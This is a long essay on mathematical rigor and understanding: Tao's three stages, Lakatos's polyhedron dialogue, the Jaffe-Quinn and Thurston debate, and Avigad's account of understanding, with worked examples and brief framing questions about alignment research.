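# Pre-rigorous, rigorous and post-rigorous thinking: what mathematicians' stages say about alignment research

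## What are the pre-rigorous, rigorous and post-rigorous stages?

The mathematician Terence Tao divides learning mathematics into three stages, which he calls pre-rigorous, rigorous and post-rigorous. A student begins with intuition and examples, then learns to define every term and prove every claim, and finally returns to an intuition corrected by proofs. Tao meant this as career advice, but others have since extended it to whole fields of research. It is tempting to apply the stages to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, because so many of the field's arguments first appeared in informal prose.

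### From intuition to proof and back

The earliest version of Tao's advice, an old page on his UCLA site called *On requests for career advice*, warns against losing intuition but doesn't mention stages. It describes undergraduates who first learn derivatives and integrals as slopes and areas. Their teachers then tell them that the proper way is to use epsilons and deltas, the symbols in the exact definition of a limit. Students need that discipline, because without it they keep making common errors. But many of them throw away their intuition, and afterwards can handle mathematics only as formal manipulation.

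Tao named the stages later, when he expanded the warning into a blog post, *There's more to mathematics than rigour and proofs*. The pre-rigorous stage lasts until the early undergraduate years. Students learn from examples and loose notions, and they compute more than they theorize. In the rigorous stage, roughly the later undergraduate and early graduate years, they redo the same material from exact definitions, and their teachers expect them to manipulate abstract objects comfortably without worrying too much about what the objects mean. The post-rigorous stage begins late in graduate school and continues indefinitely. Mathematicians are now comfortable with the foundations of their field, so they can return to analogies, infinitesimals and rough estimates, and work quickly with them.

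Tao ties the post-rigorous stage to a chosen field, which suggests that a person can be post-rigorous about differential equations and a beginner in logic. His test for the stage is whether the mathematician can convert a loose calculation into a rigorous argument whenever someone requires one. Post-rigorous mathematicians often speak in heuristic arguments, which make a conclusion plausible without proving it. First-year students also make heuristic arguments, but they can't convert them into rigorous ones.

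The step from the first stage to the second is well known to be painful, but Tao worries more about the step from the second to the third, because people can fail to take it without noticing. They learn that analogy and extrapolation from examples are "non-rigorous", stop using them, and stop progressing. One symptom is that they read papers the way a compiler reads code, so a single typo or ambiguity stops them. Tao recommends asking dumb questions and relearning the field. On the UCLA page, he says that relearning a familiar lemma means looking for other proofs, asking why each hypothesis is there, and finding a simple case where the lemma is useful. He adds that ten years after his thesis he was still learning surprising things about basic harmonic analysis, his own subject. A post on the web forum LessWrong, *a tale of two rigours*, describes a cruder method, pairing students with mentors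 such as PhD supervisors and hoping the students pick something up.

Tao also doesn't think that talent lets anyone skip straight to the post-rigorous stage. In the companion page, *There's more to mathematics than grades and exams and methods*, he compares the early training to the drill a musician needs. People who cannot understand an abstract definition or set up a proof by induction are unlikely to work effectively in higher mathematics, however good their intuition. On the UCLA page, he is blunter about those who want to dream up the grand ideas and leave the details to "lesser mortals". He writes that mathematics doesn't work like that, and that if the originator of an idea won't do the detailed work, chances are that nobody else will.

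### One false claim, three ways of thinking about it

Most calculus students would accept on first hearing that if a sequence of functions converges, so do their slopes. For example, the functions $(1+1/n)x^2$ approach $x^2$ as $n$ grows, and their slopes $2(1+1/n)x$ approach $2x$. A sketch also makes the claim look obvious, since curves that approach a limiting curve ought to approach its direction too. This reasoning is pre-rigorous, and it usually gives the right answer for the functions in a first calculus course.

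The functions $f_n(x) = \sin(nx)/n$ converge to the constant function 0 as $n$ grows. The sine stays between −1 and 1, so at $n = 100$ the height of the wave never exceeds 0.01. The limit has slope 0 everywhere, but the slope of $f_n$ at $x$ is $\cos(nx)$, which equals 1 at $x = 0$ for every $n$. So the slopes at 0 converge to 1 instead of 0. At $x = \pi$ the slopes alternate between −1 and 1, so they don't converge.

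A student in the rigorous stage would ask what "converges" means in the claim. It might mean pointwise convergence, where $f_n(x)$ approaches $f(x)$ at each fixed $x$, perhaps much more slowly at some points than at others. Or it might mean uniform convergence: for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is an $N$ such that $|f_n(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon$ for all $n \geq N$ and all $x$ at once. The claim fails even for uniform convergence, because $\sin(nx)/n$ is never more than $1/n$ away from 0 and so converges uniformly. The University of Pennsylvania's *Uniform Convergence and Differentiability* has a worse case, a sequence of differentiable functions that stay within $1/(2n)$ of $|x|$. The graph of $|x|$ has a corner at 0, so the limit has no slope there for the functions' slopes to converge to.

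The repair is to put the condition on the slopes. Suppose that each $f_n$ has a continuous derivative on an interval $[a,b]$, that the derivatives $f_n'$ converge uniformly to a function $g$, and that the values $f_n(x_0)$ converge for at least one point $x_0$. Then the $f_n$ converge uniformly to a differentiable function $f$, and $f' = g$. The proof starts from the fundamental theorem of calculus:

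$$f_n(x) = f_n(x_0) + \int_{x_0}^{x} f_n'(t)\,dt.$$

Replacing $f_n'$ with $g$ changes the integral by at most $(b-a)$ times the largest gap between $f_n'$ and $g$, and that gap shrinks to 0. So $f_n(x)$ approaches the limit of $f_n(x_0)$ plus the integral of $g$, at a rate that doesn't depend on $x$. The function $g$ is continuous because it is a uniform limit of continuous functions, so differentiating its integral gives back $g$.

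Asking whether the condition about the single point $x_0$ is necessary is the kind of dumb question Tao recommends. It is necessary, because the constant functions $f_n(x) = n$ all have slope 0, so their derivatives converge uniformly, but the functions themselves diverge to infinity. The sequence $\sin(nx)/n$ fails the main condition, since its derivatives, $\cos(nx)$, have no uniform limit on any interval.

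A trained analyst who hears the original claim sees at once, without doing any of this work, that small bumps can be steep if they are narrow. She is using the rule of thumb that differentiating a wave multiplies its height by its frequency. Here the height is $1/n$ and the frequency is $n$, so the slopes have size 1 however flat the wave gets. The notes *Sobolev Spaces* give a general version from Tao, in which taking $k$ derivatives into account multiplies the size of a wave of frequency $N$ by about $N^k$. With this rule she can settle other cases in her head. The slopes of $\sin(nx)/n^2$ tend to zero but its second derivatives do not, and $\sin(nx)/\sqrt{n}$ tends to zero while its slopes grow without limit. Integration divides by the frequency, so small slopes guarantee small changes in height. The converse fails, which is why the theorem has a condition on the derivatives.

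She thinks in pictures again, like the first-year student. But her picture allows for the narrow steep bump, and she can write down the integral if someone doubts her.

This is close to Tao's ideal, in which "every heuristic argument naturally suggests its rigorous counterpart, and vice versa". The "vice versa" means that someone who has checked the proof line by line can also say what it is about, which here is that no narrow, steep bumps survive in the limit. A student stuck in the second stage could recite the theorem without knowing this.

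### How people go wrong at each stage

In a later addition to the blog page, Tao points out that mathematicians at every stage make formal mistakes, but the kind of mistake differs by stage. Pre-rigorous mathematicians apply rules blindly because they don't understand how the formalism works, and they may not see an error even after someone shows it to them. For example, a calculus student might swap a limit with a derivative because it worked last time. If someone shows him the counterexample $\sin(nx)/n$, he may dismiss it as a rare exception and keep making the same mistake.

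People in the rigorous stage make mistakes because their formal understanding still has gaps, or because they have too little intuition to check whether a result is plausible. They get a sign wrong, or they cite a theorem without verifying a crucial hypothesis. For example, they might check that the functions converge uniformly when the theorem requires the derivatives to converge uniformly. Once someone points out the mistake, they can usually see it and often fix it.

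The post-rigorous mathematician reasons mostly by intuition and then translates the result into formal language, sometimes badly. Tao describes papers by such mathematicians that contain local errors but are sound as a whole, because a later error cancels an earlier one. But when a beginner or a purely formal reasoner has no intuition to check a mistake against, the mistake can spread through the argument until the conclusion is nonsense.

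So the number of errors on the page is a poor guide to a writer's stage. A better guide is what happens after the errors are corrected, especially whether the main conclusion survives. Tao gives no data for any of this. He is one very good mathematician describing his own field to students, and he says the division is rough.

### Rigorous does not mean formal

Logicians have a stricter standard than the one Tao's students learn. A formal proof is written in a logical language so that a computer can check every step. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, quotes the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, who held that a proof is rigorous if it is or could be written as a chain of permitted inferences from the standard axioms of set theory. Hamami thinks this is too strict, because the proofs mathematicians ordinarily accept depart from it a good deal. Tao's second stage requires only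 exact definitions and steps that a competent reader can check one at a time. The proof about slopes above is rigorous in that sense, though no computer could check it as written.

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013), observes that journal proofs tend to be sketchy, giving readers just enough to rebuild the argument if they want to. On her reading, most academic mathematicians are not working at the rigorous stage when they publish, so an informal style alone doesn't show that the writer skipped that stage. She compares intuition to the party in a debate who puts forward a hypothesis, and rigor to the opponent who tries to refute it. On this view, a large part of mathematical training consists in learning to raise the opponent's objections oneself.

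### Lakatos sorted proofs, Tao sorts people

Imre Lakatos used a similar trio of terms before Tao. Lakatos (1922–1974) was a Hungarian-born philosopher, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his philosophy of mathematics as anti-formalist. His posthumous essay *What does a mathematical proof prove?* (1978) divides everything that mathematicians and logicians accept as proof into pre-formal, formal and post-formal proofs, and counts the pre-formal and post-formal kinds as informal.

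A pre-formal proof is an argument about figures or numbers that doesn't start from a fixed list of axioms. A formal proof is a sequence of formulas in a stated system, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A post-formal proof is an argument in ordinary language about such a system. An example is the argument that swapping the words "point" and "line" in any theorem of plane projective geometry always gives another theorem, since this argument is not itself a derivation inside the geometry. Lakatos refused to regard informal proofs as formal ones with gaps. He compared that view to the mistake of early educationalists who saw a child as a miniature adult. In *Lakatos and Hersh on Mathematical Proof*, Bayat finds that both Lakatos and the mathematician Reuben Hersh distinguish a formal and an informal meaning of "proof" and hold that human factors affect the informal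 kind.

The two schemes overlap less than their prefixes suggest, because Lakatos classifies proofs while Tao classifies people by what they have learned. One mathematician could produce all three of Lakatos's kinds of proof in a week. An expert may write a pre-formal proof if nobody has yet built the formal theory, whereas Tao's pre-rigorous student can always learn an existing theory in a later course. The contrast isn't perfectly clean, since Lakatos admits in the same essay that he would also like to find a pattern of historical development in his three kinds, though that pattern would describe the history of mathematics rather than anyone's education.

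Tao's stages describe how a person develops, but people have rather casually extended them to whole fields. Daly (2016), in *Computational Math and Terence Tao's three stages of mathematics*, quoted the stages to the developers of the computer algebra system Axiom and placed all of computational mathematics in the first. He complained that its programmers write code that "sort-of works", with no attempt at formality and often no references to the literature. His complaint is about what the field produces, so it could be right even though many of those programmers may well have passed through the rigorous stage as students.

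### Alignment, agent foundations and the forums

AI alignment is partly engineering, in which researchers train and test actual systems, and partly argument, in which they try to work out what very capable systems would do and why. Alignment is difficult because designers have to convey what they want through examples, rewards or instructions, and a system can satisfy all of these and still pursue something else.

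Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals and rational choice are, meant to help with alignment. Its researchers ask, for example, what it would mean for a program to have a goal. It looks more like mathematics than any other work on alignment does.

Much of the argument appears on LessWrong and its more specialized sister site, the Alignment Forum, where researchers and amateurs publish posts without journal review and other users comment on them. Some LessWrong users know Tao's vocabulary. *a tale of two rigours* recommends that readers know it beforehand, though the post is about how universities teach mathematics.

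Tao's scheme assumes that a rigorous theory exists and that someone can teach it. William Thurston, another Fields medalist, held that proofs serve understanding more than certainty, and Tao, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), now asks what mathematics is for if AI can soon do a reasonable share of it. Both concerns affect how much it would matter if a field lacked a rigorous stage. One question for alignment is whether its researchers skip the years of exact definitions and checked proofs and go directly from first intuitions to confident judgments about the big picture. Another is whether an informal forum argument about how advanced AI systems will behave comes before rigor or after it, and whether its writer could produce the exact version if asked.

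## What is a proof for, if certainty is not its main use?

Lakatos thought that failed proofs were among the most useful things mathematicians produce, but they would be worthless if the only use of a proof were to make a theorem certain. His best-known work, *Proofs and Refutations* (published in a journal in 1963–64 and as a book in 1976), is a dialogue set in an imaginary classroom. A teacher presents a proof, his pupils keep finding faults in it, and the theorem improves as a result.

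### What the pupils learn from a bad proof

The class is studying polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a tetrahedron, 4 − 6 + 4 = 2. The conjecture, which goes back to Leonhard Euler, is that $V - E + F = 2$ for every polyhedron.

The teacher's proof is a version of one by Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and its surface is thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a table. Because one face is gone, it is enough to show that the flat network has $V - E + F = 1$. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so $V - E + F$ stays the same. Then remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a vertex and a face, so $V - E + F$ still doesn't change. The last triangle has $3 - 3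 + 1 = 1$, so the flat network also had $V - E + F = 1$.

One pupil objects that he could remove a triangle from the middle of the network. That removes a face but no edges or vertices, so the total drops by 1. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample because it refutes a step of the proof but not the theorem. The step is easy to repair by removing triangles only from the outside, in an order that keeps the network in one piece.

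Other pupils offer counterexamples to the theorem itself. A hollow cube (a solid cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside it) has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A square picture frame with mitred corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, so 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

Two groups of pupils try to save the theorem without looking at the proof. One declares that the hollow cube was never a polyhedron, a move Lakatos calls monster-barring. The other, more cautious, restricts the theorem to convex polyhedra, solids with no dents or holes, where nobody has found an exception. But the equation also holds for plenty of dented solids, and the restriction doesn't explain why.

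The better response is to ask which step each counterexample breaks. If you cut a face out of the picture frame, the rest still has a hole through it, so it can't be stretched flat. If you cut a face out of the hollow cube's outer surface, the inner surface is still a closed box. Both examples break the step "remove a face and stretch the rest flat", which the class had accepted without noticing that it was an assumption. So they make it a condition of the theorem. They call a polyhedron *simple* if it can be stretched flat once one face is removed, and they restrict the theorem to simple polyhedra, including those with dents. This definition came from the failed step of the proof, and it would have been hard to find by studying cubes.

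Then somebody glues a small cube onto the middle of one face of a larger cube. This solid is simple, but it gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The proof fails at the diagonals. The large face is now a square ring, and the first line drawn from its inner to its outer border adds an edge but no face, because it doesn't cut the ring in two. The theorem therefore needs a second condition, that any line drawn across a face divides it.

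Topologists later found a rule that covers the exceptions. As long as the faces meet the second condition, each closed surface shaped like a sphere contributes 2 to $V - E + F$, and each hole through a surface subtracts 2. The hollow cube has two such surfaces, so its total is 4, and the frame has one surface with one hole, so its total is 0. Topologists came to use this total, once thought to be 2 for every solid, to tell surfaces apart.

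Lakatos made up the classroom discussion and put much of the real, messier history in his footnotes. He also chose an easy example. Anyone can count the corners of a picture frame, so the class never argues for long about whether a proposed counterexample really is one.

### Jaffe and Quinn's warning

Lakatos's pupils always have a proof to attack, but in 1993 the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn asked what happens to a field when proofs are never produced. In *Theoretical Mathematics*, they divide mathematical work into speculation, which they call "theoretical" by analogy with theoretical physics, and the rigorous work that corrects it. Proof plays the role of experiment in this analogy, because it makes claims reliable and the search for it often turns up something unexpected. They therefore count insight as a use of proof, but only as a by-product.

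Jaffe and Quinn wrote their paper because string theorists, above all Edward Witten, were making many striking mathematical claims without proofs, and some mathematicians had begun to imitate them. They accept conjectures that are labelled as conjectures. The Weil conjectures in number theory and geometry, for example, gave other people a goal to work toward, and everybody knew that most of the credit would go to whoever proved them. In their view, the trouble starts when someone presents a speculation as a theorem and claims credit for it.

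"Theoretical Mathematics", by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, gives as its most famous case the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which it describes as collapsing after a generation of brilliant speculation. As late as 1946, André Weil felt he had to defend his interest in the subject. Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895 founded algebraic topology, but the subject took another fifteen or twenty years to develop, a delay Jaffe and Quinn blame on Poincaré for claiming too much and proving too little. In 1954 Andrei Kolmogorov announced that certain regular motions of a mechanical system survive a small disturbance. His outline touched on the main ideas, but most readers couldn't rebuild a proof from it, and complete proofs came only from Vladimir Arnold in 1959 and Jürgen Moser in 1962.

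One case involved Jaffe himself. In 1973 two respected Russian mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result about quantum field theory that he and two colleagues had been trying to prove. When no proof had appeared after two years, the three resumed work and eventually found two proofs. A couple of years later the Russians retracted their announcement.

Jaffe and Quinn attribute the damage mainly to how mathematicians assign credit. Mathematicians don't reward the same result twice, so once a famous person has claimed a theorem, whoever fills in the details gets little credit. Someone who verifies X's conjecture gets much more credit than someone who fills in the details of X's theorem, even if the work is identical. Mathematicians therefore move to other problems and leave a "dead area" behind. Meanwhile, nobody knows which parts of the literature are safe to build on.

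They also worry about students, in terms close to Tao's. In their account, people who speculate well have usually been trained in careful, rigorous mathematics first, and they owe their good judgment to that training. Students who skip it and go straight to speculation mostly fail, and some end up able only to manipulate jargon.

Their remedy is "truth in advertising", which means that authors should either give complete proofs or admit that the work is incomplete. In speculative papers, "conjecture" should replace "theorem" and "predict" should replace "show", and the title or abstract should warn the reader. They also think a major share of the credit should go to whoever supplies the proof, and that journals should stop publishing research announcements, except as summaries of full papers already accepted somewhere.

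### Fifteen replies

The *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* invited responses and printed fifteen of them. Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), agreed that mathematicians should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments, but he found the tone authoritarian and thought the policy would condemn the subject to "an arthritic old age". He also gave a counterexample to the theory of credit. W. V. D. Hodge's own proof of the main result in his theory of harmonic forms was faulty because he didn't know enough analysis. Better analysts supplied correct proofs, so people were apparently willing to do the repair work even though Hodge kept the glory.

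The historical cases are weaker than they look. Morris Hirsch replied that Poincaré was being as rigorous as he could by the standards of his day, not speculating. When the young Poul Heegaard pointed out mistakes in his work in 1898, Poincaré admitted them and repaired them within a year. In 1900 he claimed that certain numbers, which roughly count a space's holes, are enough to identify the three-dimensional sphere. In 1904 he saw that he had neglected the loops in the space, gave a counterexample to his own claim, and stated the corrected version that became the Poincaré conjecture. That sounds less like a dead area than like the classroom in Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, where pupils use counterexamples to improve a conjecture. Hirsch adds that fifteen years was not long at the pace of the time.

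Jaffe and Quinn called René Thom's early work generally solid and his later work on singularities (roughly, the points where a smooth map folds or pinches) less firm. Christopher Zeeman protested that the work on singularities was firm, but Thom wrote that Jaffe and Quinn's description was fairly accurate. He said that colleagues such as Henri Cartan and Jean-Pierre Serre had kept him acceptably rigorous, and that after his Fields Medal in 1958 he gave way to his natural tendencies, with eventually disastrous results. If he is right about himself, his rigor depended partly on the people around him, and a mathematician who has passed through Tao's second stage can still need colleagues who ask for proofs.

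The historian Jeremy Gray pointed out that labels don't help with honest mistakes. As far as he knew, every author in the cautionary tales had believed his results were correct, and expert referees had often agreed. An author who thinks he has a proof will not write "conjecture" in the title. Gray also feared that a respectable category for unproved work would tempt good mathematicians to stop trying to prove things, even though they are often the most likely to succeed.

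Albert Schwarz, a mathematical physicist, thought the single word "conjecture" was too coarse. In 1987 he guessed that a recently discovered invariant of knots came from quantum field theory. A year later Witten gave a long heuristic argument for the connection, which led to hundreds of papers. Under the proposed rules, Schwarz's guess and Witten's argument would both count as conjectures. Schwarz wanted several grades, from a complete proof, through a proof with gaps that can be filled without new ideas, to an argument that the author's own methods cannot make rigorous.

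Schwarz gives a short example of a proof whose main value wasn't certainty. Carl Friedrich Gauss computed that the length of a particular curve agreed with a kind of average to many decimal places. He could have made a coincidence as improbable as he liked by computing more digits. Instead he proved the equality, and in doing so discovered properties of elliptic functions that are much more interesting than the equality itself.

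### Thurston changes the question

Thurston was one of the people Jaffe and Quinn had named. They complained about his geometrization theorem, which concerns three-dimensional manifolds. These are spaces that look like ordinary space near each point but may close up or loop around on a large scale. Thurston had conjectured that every such space breaks into pieces with a standard geometry, and he announced a proof for a large class of them, the Haken manifolds. Jaffe and Quinn wrote that he had never fully published the proof and that the claim had become a roadblock for many investigators.

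In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), Thurston argues that asking how mathematicians prove theorems assumes that theorems are the product. He prefers to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. As evidence, he cites the controversy after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove that four colors suffice for any map. He thinks few of the critics doubted the theorem, and that they wanted to understand why it was true. He compares this to beginners with a computer who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realize they didn't want the list.

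He illustrates understanding with the derivative. A mathematician can think of it as a ratio of infinitesimal changes, as a rule for symbols ($x^n$ becomes $nx^{n-1}$), as a condition with epsilons and deltas, as the slope of a tangent, as a speed, as the best linear approximation near a point, or as what the graph looks like under stronger and stronger microscopes. He remembers absorbing each of these separately and then working to reconcile them. The differences between these ways of thinking begin to disappear once someone writes each one down exactly, but they help with different problems. The symbolic rule doesn't help explain why $|x|$ has no derivative at 0, while the microscope view shows it at once, because the corner looks just as sharp at every magnification.

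The essay's epsilon–delta line contains a slip that illustrates its point rather well. In the correct version, $d$ is the derivative of $f$ at $x$ if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that the fraction $(f(x+h)-f(x))/h$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $d$ for every nonzero step $h$ smaller than $\delta$ in size. The printed version requires only that the fraction lie within $\delta$ of $d$. Taken literally, it allows 5 to be the derivative of $f(x) = x$. The fraction always equals 1, which differs from 5 by 4, so $\delta = 10$ satisfies the condition. No analyst would draw this conclusion, because she knows what the line is for and corrects it as she reads, perhaps without noticing.

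As a graduate student at Berkeley, Thurston was suspicious of how casually people cited results. Everybody in the field knew that some published theorems were false, and some accepted facts had no written source. But when he asked about a doubtful claim, people could explain and prove it, or send him to someone who could. He came to think that the reliability of mathematics depends mostly on knowledge held by the community, which the documents support. He writes that people are not very good at checking the formal correctness of a proof, but they are quite good at detecting its weak points.

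This applies Tao's test for a post-rigorous mathematician to a whole field. The test is whether somebody can supply the details when asked, and both men assume that somebody will ask.

Thurston still considers careful proofs that survive scrutiny very important, and he says he is not advocating "any weakening of our community standard of proof". He wants mathematicians to take more care and to make proofs so clear and simple that any weakness is easy to detect. He says he worked hard on the disputed theorem, checking the proof and testing it against independent information. By "proved" he means that he had a complete flow of ideas, including the details, that had withstood a great deal of scrutiny by himself and others.

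### Two fields, one author

The most interesting evidence in the essay is a comparison between two periods of Thurston's career. He first worked on foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, somewhat like the pages of a book. He quickly proved dramatic theorems and published the most important ones in respectable papers. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians were advising each other not to enter it because Thurston was cleaning it out, and graduate students stopped studying it.

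He doesn't believe the interesting problems had run out. His papers relied on background that few readers shared and included remarks that most of them found cryptic, so the subject was very hard to enter. He had also assumed that people wanted only answers, but they wanted to understand things for themselves and to have theorems left to prove.

With three-manifolds he did nearly the opposite. He sent lecture notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and tried to put his real thoughts into them. Readers told him that the notes were beautiful and that their seminar had just spent three weeks on the details of one section. At a summer workshop in 1980 he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour with analysts, while for other parts the reverse was true. He was slow to publish everything he could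 prove, which left credit for others. By 1994 many mathematicians had a working understanding of the subject, and some had found other proofs of his theorem.

Foliations are an awkward case for Jaffe and Quinn because Thurston proved his theorems and mathematicians left the field anyway. Their explanation still fits quite well without the part about missing proofs. People leave when there is no credit left to earn and the subject is too hard to get into, and a complete but unreadable proof can cause both.

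The comparison is weak evidence, though, because it covers only two cases and Thurston judges both himself. He changed his writing style, his pace of publication and his subject at the same time, and three-manifolds might have attracted people however he wrote. His critics say the disputed theorem became a roadblock, while he describes thriving activity. Armand Borel, although he disliked the Jaffe–Quinn article, also suspected that the lack of solid foundations had harmed Thurston's program. Thurston correctly predicted that a proof of the full conjecture would not come from extending his own argument, and Grigori Perelman's proof of 2002–03 used a quite different method.

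### Who needs the written proof?

In *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn call Thurston's essay extremely thoughtful but concede very little. They accept that journal papers are a bad introduction to a subject, but call them the "whetstones" that give the final edge to mastery, and a last resort for anyone who can't learn the subject another way. They suggest that Thurston is a mathematician of extraordinary power who should be careful about generalizing from what works for him. Someone at a major center can ask a colleague down the hall. Gray had made a similar point about people who work elsewhere, and Jaffe and Quinn extend it to later generations, who will have only the documents.

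The two sides also disagree about Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he had announced in 1993 and which was still unsettled as they wrote. Thurston observes that experts came to believe the proof on the basis of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn reply that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993, so the written proof was what counted. The proof did have a gap, which Wiles closed the following year with help from Richard Taylor. The experts were right about the approach, but they couldn't tell from the high-level ideas that one part of the argument didn't work, and someone had to read the manuscript to find the problem.

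Thurston seems right about how experts come to believe a proof, and Jaffe and Quinn seem right about what outsiders can rely on. Experts may be able to answer every question in person but leave nothing usable for people who have no way to ask them.

### Can one mathematician speak for mathematics?

Thurston's essay became much better known than the article by Jaffe and Quinn that he was answering. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?* (2020), counted more than 900 citations of the essay across its reprints, many by writers on education and philosophy who quote it as a neutral report on how mathematics works. They object that Thurston was defending himself. Jaffe and Quinn had effectively accused him of claiming honors he hadn't earned, and he was explaining why he had talked about his results in public before publishing verified proofs. He said he first had to teach people the concepts,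 or nobody could have reviewed the work.

They think this argument is sound but narrow. It covers only the rare case in which one person is so far ahead that no competent referees exist yet. It doesn't show that understanding should come before checking in a school classroom, or in a field with plenty of people able to check. Even in the rare case, the process can stall. Shinichi Mochizuki built a large new theory to prove the ABC conjecture, a statement in number theory. When Hanna and Larvor wrote, the few people who understood the theory were mostly his students and associates, and other mathematicians couldn't reach a verdict.

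They object more broadly that mathematicians disagree with one another, so a quotation from one of them establishes only that the opinion is worth discussing. In one experiment they describe, researchers showed 109 mathematicians a short calculus argument for the integral of $1/x$ and asked whether it was a valid proof. Twenty-nine said yes and 80 said no, and those who said no gave three different reasons. In another, 112 mathematicians rated a proof from a book of famously elegant proofs, and a majority placed it below the midpoint for beauty. When the experimenters repeated the study and told some participants which book the proof came from, pure mathematicians rated it more beautiful.

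The validity result is weaker evidence against Thurston than it seems, because he claimed that a community is good at catching errors, and these people were answering alone, perhaps in a hurry. Hanna and Larvor also suggest that some of the 29 may have meant that they could turn the argument into a valid proof, which is how Tao's post-rigorous mathematicians read. The result about beauty is more worrying for anyone who values understanding. If a famous source can improve a mathematician's opinion of a proof, it could plausibly also make her feel that she has understood something.

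Harriss and Stange (2026) retell the dispute in *Mathematical Illustration*, a defence of pictures in mathematics, and admit to telling the story through famous names, as Hanna and Larvor complain others do. This is hard to avoid, and the same caution applies to Tao's stages. Hanna and Larvor also say that they had to search for disagreements between mathematicians, and found them in fairly obscure places.

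### What understanding consists of

"Understanding" has so far been used loosely here, and Thurston never defines it. In *Mathematical Understanding*, the logician Jeremy Avigad (2026) proposes a definition that someone could check. He holds that understanding a piece of mathematics means having certain abilities to reason with it. If a teacher says that a student understands complex analysis and is asked what she means, she will list the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can state and apply correctly. On Avigad's view, a theory of understanding should describe such abilities and needn't explain how a brain, a computer or a research community comes to have them.

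His example is an old fact about numbers. The numbers 5 and 13 are both sums of two squares, since $5 = 2^2 + 1^2$ and $13 = 3^2 + 2^2$. Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, in two ways: $8^2 + 1^2$ and $7^2 + 4^2$. In general, if two numbers are each the sum of two whole-number squares, so is their product. School algebra proves it:

$$(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2) = (ac-bd)^2 + (ad+bc)^2.$$

Anyone can check this by multiplying out both sides. The check leaves no doubt that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show where the right-hand side came from.

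The other proof uses numbers of the form $a + bi$, where $i^2 = -1$ and $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. The norm of such a number is the number times its mirror image, $(a+bi)(a-bi) = a^2+b^2$, so sums of two squares are exactly the norms. The mirror image of a product is the product of the mirror images, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The theorem follows immediately. For example, multiplying $2+i$ by $3+2i$ gives $4+7i$, whose norm is $4^2+7^2 = 65$, the product of the norms $5$ and $13$.

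Both proofs make the theorem equally certain, so anything the second one adds must be something other than certainty. Avigad's definition suggests looking at what a reader can now do, though he also mentions the aha moment the proof gives people. She can explain why 65 has two representations: replacing $3+2i$ with its mirror image $3-2i$ gives $8-i$, and hence $8^2+1^2$. She can also invent a new theorem. If she uses $\sqrt{-2}$ in place of $i$, the norm becomes $a^2+2b^2$, and the same argument shows that the product of two numbers of this form also has this form. For example, $3 = 1^2 + 2\cdot 1^2$ and $11 = 3^2 + 2\cdot 1^2$, and their product is $33 = 1^2 + 2 \cdot 4^2$. Someone who had only multiplied out the brackets would have to guess a new identity.

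This also explains what people mean when they complain that one can verify a proof line by line without understanding it. Avigad quotes Poincaré, who wrote that most people want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. A reader who knows that could have found the proof, or at least could repair it if a line were missing. Avigad thinks this understanding is also why mathematicians trust long proofs. A fully formal derivation can be enormously long, and a single error ruins it, so it would be surprising if people judged correctness by imagining one.

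His account is more a program than a finished theory. He admits that the list of abilities behind "understanding groups" or "understanding numbers" is vague and changes with the context, and he offers no way to decide how many are enough. But his account separates understanding from the feeling of understanding. A reader who has had the aha moment but can't do anything new afterwards probably hasn't understood the proof.

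### What Thurston's view does not excuse

Thurston's view gives good reasons to value explanation. If the product of mathematics is understanding, a second proof of a known theorem can be worth as much as the first, and so can lecture notes or a well-chosen definition. A correct proof that nobody can follow is only partly successful, and this matters more now that machines can produce results that are, in Harriss and Stange's words, "certified but unilluminating".

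Proofs are still needed because pictures can mislead. Harriss and Stange, who want mathematicians to trust pictures more, give the example of the Mandelbrot set. This is the set of points in the plane for which repeating a simple calculation gives results that stay bounded. People learned a great deal from early computer images of the set, but the images showed small specks around the main body that looked disconnected, as Benoit Mandelbrot noted. In 1982 Adrien Douady and John Hubbard proved that the set is connected, so the images were wrong on this point.

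A writer also can't use Thurston's defence just because they are insightful. Thurston had a proof, had tried hard to break it, and spent years answering questions from people competent to find a hole in it. The algebraist Saunders Mac Lane recalls arguing with Atiyah in 1982 about how to do research. Mac Lane started from definitions and calculated, while Atiyah started from a vague situation and reached the definitions near the end. But they agreed completely that the final result should be theorems with proofs.

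Lakatos needs proofs as much as Mac Lane does, though he is sometimes taken for an enemy of rigor. The class learned something from the picture frame because the teacher had written out his steps, including "stretch the rest flat". If he had said only that polyhedra obviously have this property, the class would have learned from the frame only that he was wrong, and he could have replied that a frame wasn't the sort of thing he meant.

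## Can stages drawn from mathematics describe a field whose definitions are still missing?

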